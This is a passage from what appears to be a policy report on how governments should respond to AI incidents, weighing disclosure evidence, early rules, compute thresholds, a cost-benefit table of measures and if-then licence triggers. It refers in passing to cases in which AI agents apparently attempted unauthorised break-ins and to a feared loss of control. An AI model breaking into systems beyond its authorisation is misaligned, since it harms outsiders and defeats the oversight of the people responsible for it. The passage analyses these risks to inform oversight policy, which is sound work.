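OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face was already investigating and might have found out anyway. A company may also admit some incidents to gain trust while keeping quiet about others. Disclosures against a company's interest are therefore good evidence that the incidents happened, but not of how common such incidents are.

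The evidence for capability and exposure depends less on trusting AI developers, because AISI ran the Zero Energy tests itself and software maintainers can check reported flaws in their own code. The evidence for the control premise depends much more on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to reveal. A government that distrusts these companies has a good reason to seek independent access to their records soon.

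### Rules made too early

Early rules can write the wrong lesson into law. In August 2026, a legislator who had read only the Hugging Face reports might have required developers to isolate their cyber tests. A month later, the public learned that the agent in the Medicare case had been researching health spending, so such a rule would not have covered it.

Governments are also unsure which remedies work. The UN panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, but little evidence of their real-world effects. A government in a hurry might therefore adopt a rule that achieves nothing and believe it has dealt with the problem.

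*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of the internet to argue for acting early. Some of the internet's first technical decisions persisted even as new risks emerged, so the report recommends building safety into early designs and keeping policies flexible. But early rules can persist too, which is a reason for legislators to be cautious. A law that expires after three years unless renewed limits the damage from a mistake, while a treaty between dozens of states is much harder to correct.

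Rules can also favour large companies. Suppose reporting and audits cost every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million. Large developers might therefore support rules partly because smaller rivals can't afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's inquiry that they would welcome rules on reporting breaches. Their motive could be public spirit, self-interest or both.

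One answer, which Casper and colleagues defend, is to apply the rules only to models that exceed a certain training cost or amount of computing power. Such a rule could have covered OpenAI in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases while exempting most small firms. It would miss a small company that cheaply modifies an open-weight model, and this gap will matter more as these models become more capable.

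### Measures worth taking either way

How much evidence a government needs before adopting a measure depends on what the measure costs and whether it can be reversed. If a measure costs *C* and has a probability *p* of preventing a loss *L*, it pays for itself when *p* is at least *C/L*. A warning network that cost $10 million a year would be worth the money if it had at least a 2% chance each year of preventing a $500 million loss. A one-year halt to frontier training that cost $100 billion would need the same chance of preventing a $5 trillion loss.

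These figures are invented, but they show why the same uncertain evidence can justify one measure and not another. They also show that people who disagree about licences often disagree about how severe the harm could be. Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill millions of people will accept very heavy burdens to reduce even a small chance of it.

The table below sorts some of the main proposals. The "alarming reading" is that training is giving agents goals of their own and that their abilities will keep doubling. If that reading is wrong, the break-ins were ordinary security failures and progress will slow, but criminals will still have the AI systems that exist today.

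| Measure | Cost | Can governments undo it? | Worth doing if the alarming reading is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contacts and common incident terms | Low | Easily | Yes, because they help with ordinary intrusions |
| Funding for software maintainers | Moderate | Easily, by ending the funding | Yes, because human attackers exploit the same flaws |
| Shared safety research and tests | Low to moderate | Mostly, though published results stay public | Yes, because customers also need reliable systems |
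| Isolation and monitoring of agent tests | Moderate | Fairly easily | Yes, because poor security alone can harm outsiders |
| Compulsory incident reports | Moderate | By repealing the law or letting it expire | Probably, if small incidents need only a short form |
| Outside inspections of developers | High | Partly, because leaked secrets stay leaked | Uncertain |
| Limits on open-weight releases | High for users and defenders | Yes, by allowing the release later | Uncertain, though the risk of misuse may justify short delays |
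| Licences for training frontier models | High | In law, but developers can't recover lost time | Probably not |

The case for acting now is strongest for the first four measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party "at little to no competitive cost". That seems right for methods of monitoring agents, but less so for cyber tests, which could help a rival improve its attacks. Funding maintainers fits the National Academies' view that long-term security will depend more on resilience than on restricting access to AI.

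Open-weight models are a special case because a developer can release a delayed model later but can't take back a released one. This favours a short delay for testing when a model might be dangerous. Defenders also use open-weight models, so a delay hinders them too, and an indefinite ban would need much stronger evidence than a delay of a few weeks.

The evidence does not yet justify international licences for training, but if the alarming reading is right, starting to negotiate them after a disaster would be too late. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger stricter rules. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar "if-then" commitments for developers. A law could, for example, introduce licences if two independent institutes found that agents with ordinary commercial safeguards attempted unauthorised break-ins more than once in a million tasks.

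The institutes would then have to measure that rate. Even if they found no attempted break-ins, they would need to check about three million representative tasks to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Developers could supply that many records from ordinary use, but few institutes could produce them alone, so the law would also have to give the institutes access to developers' records.
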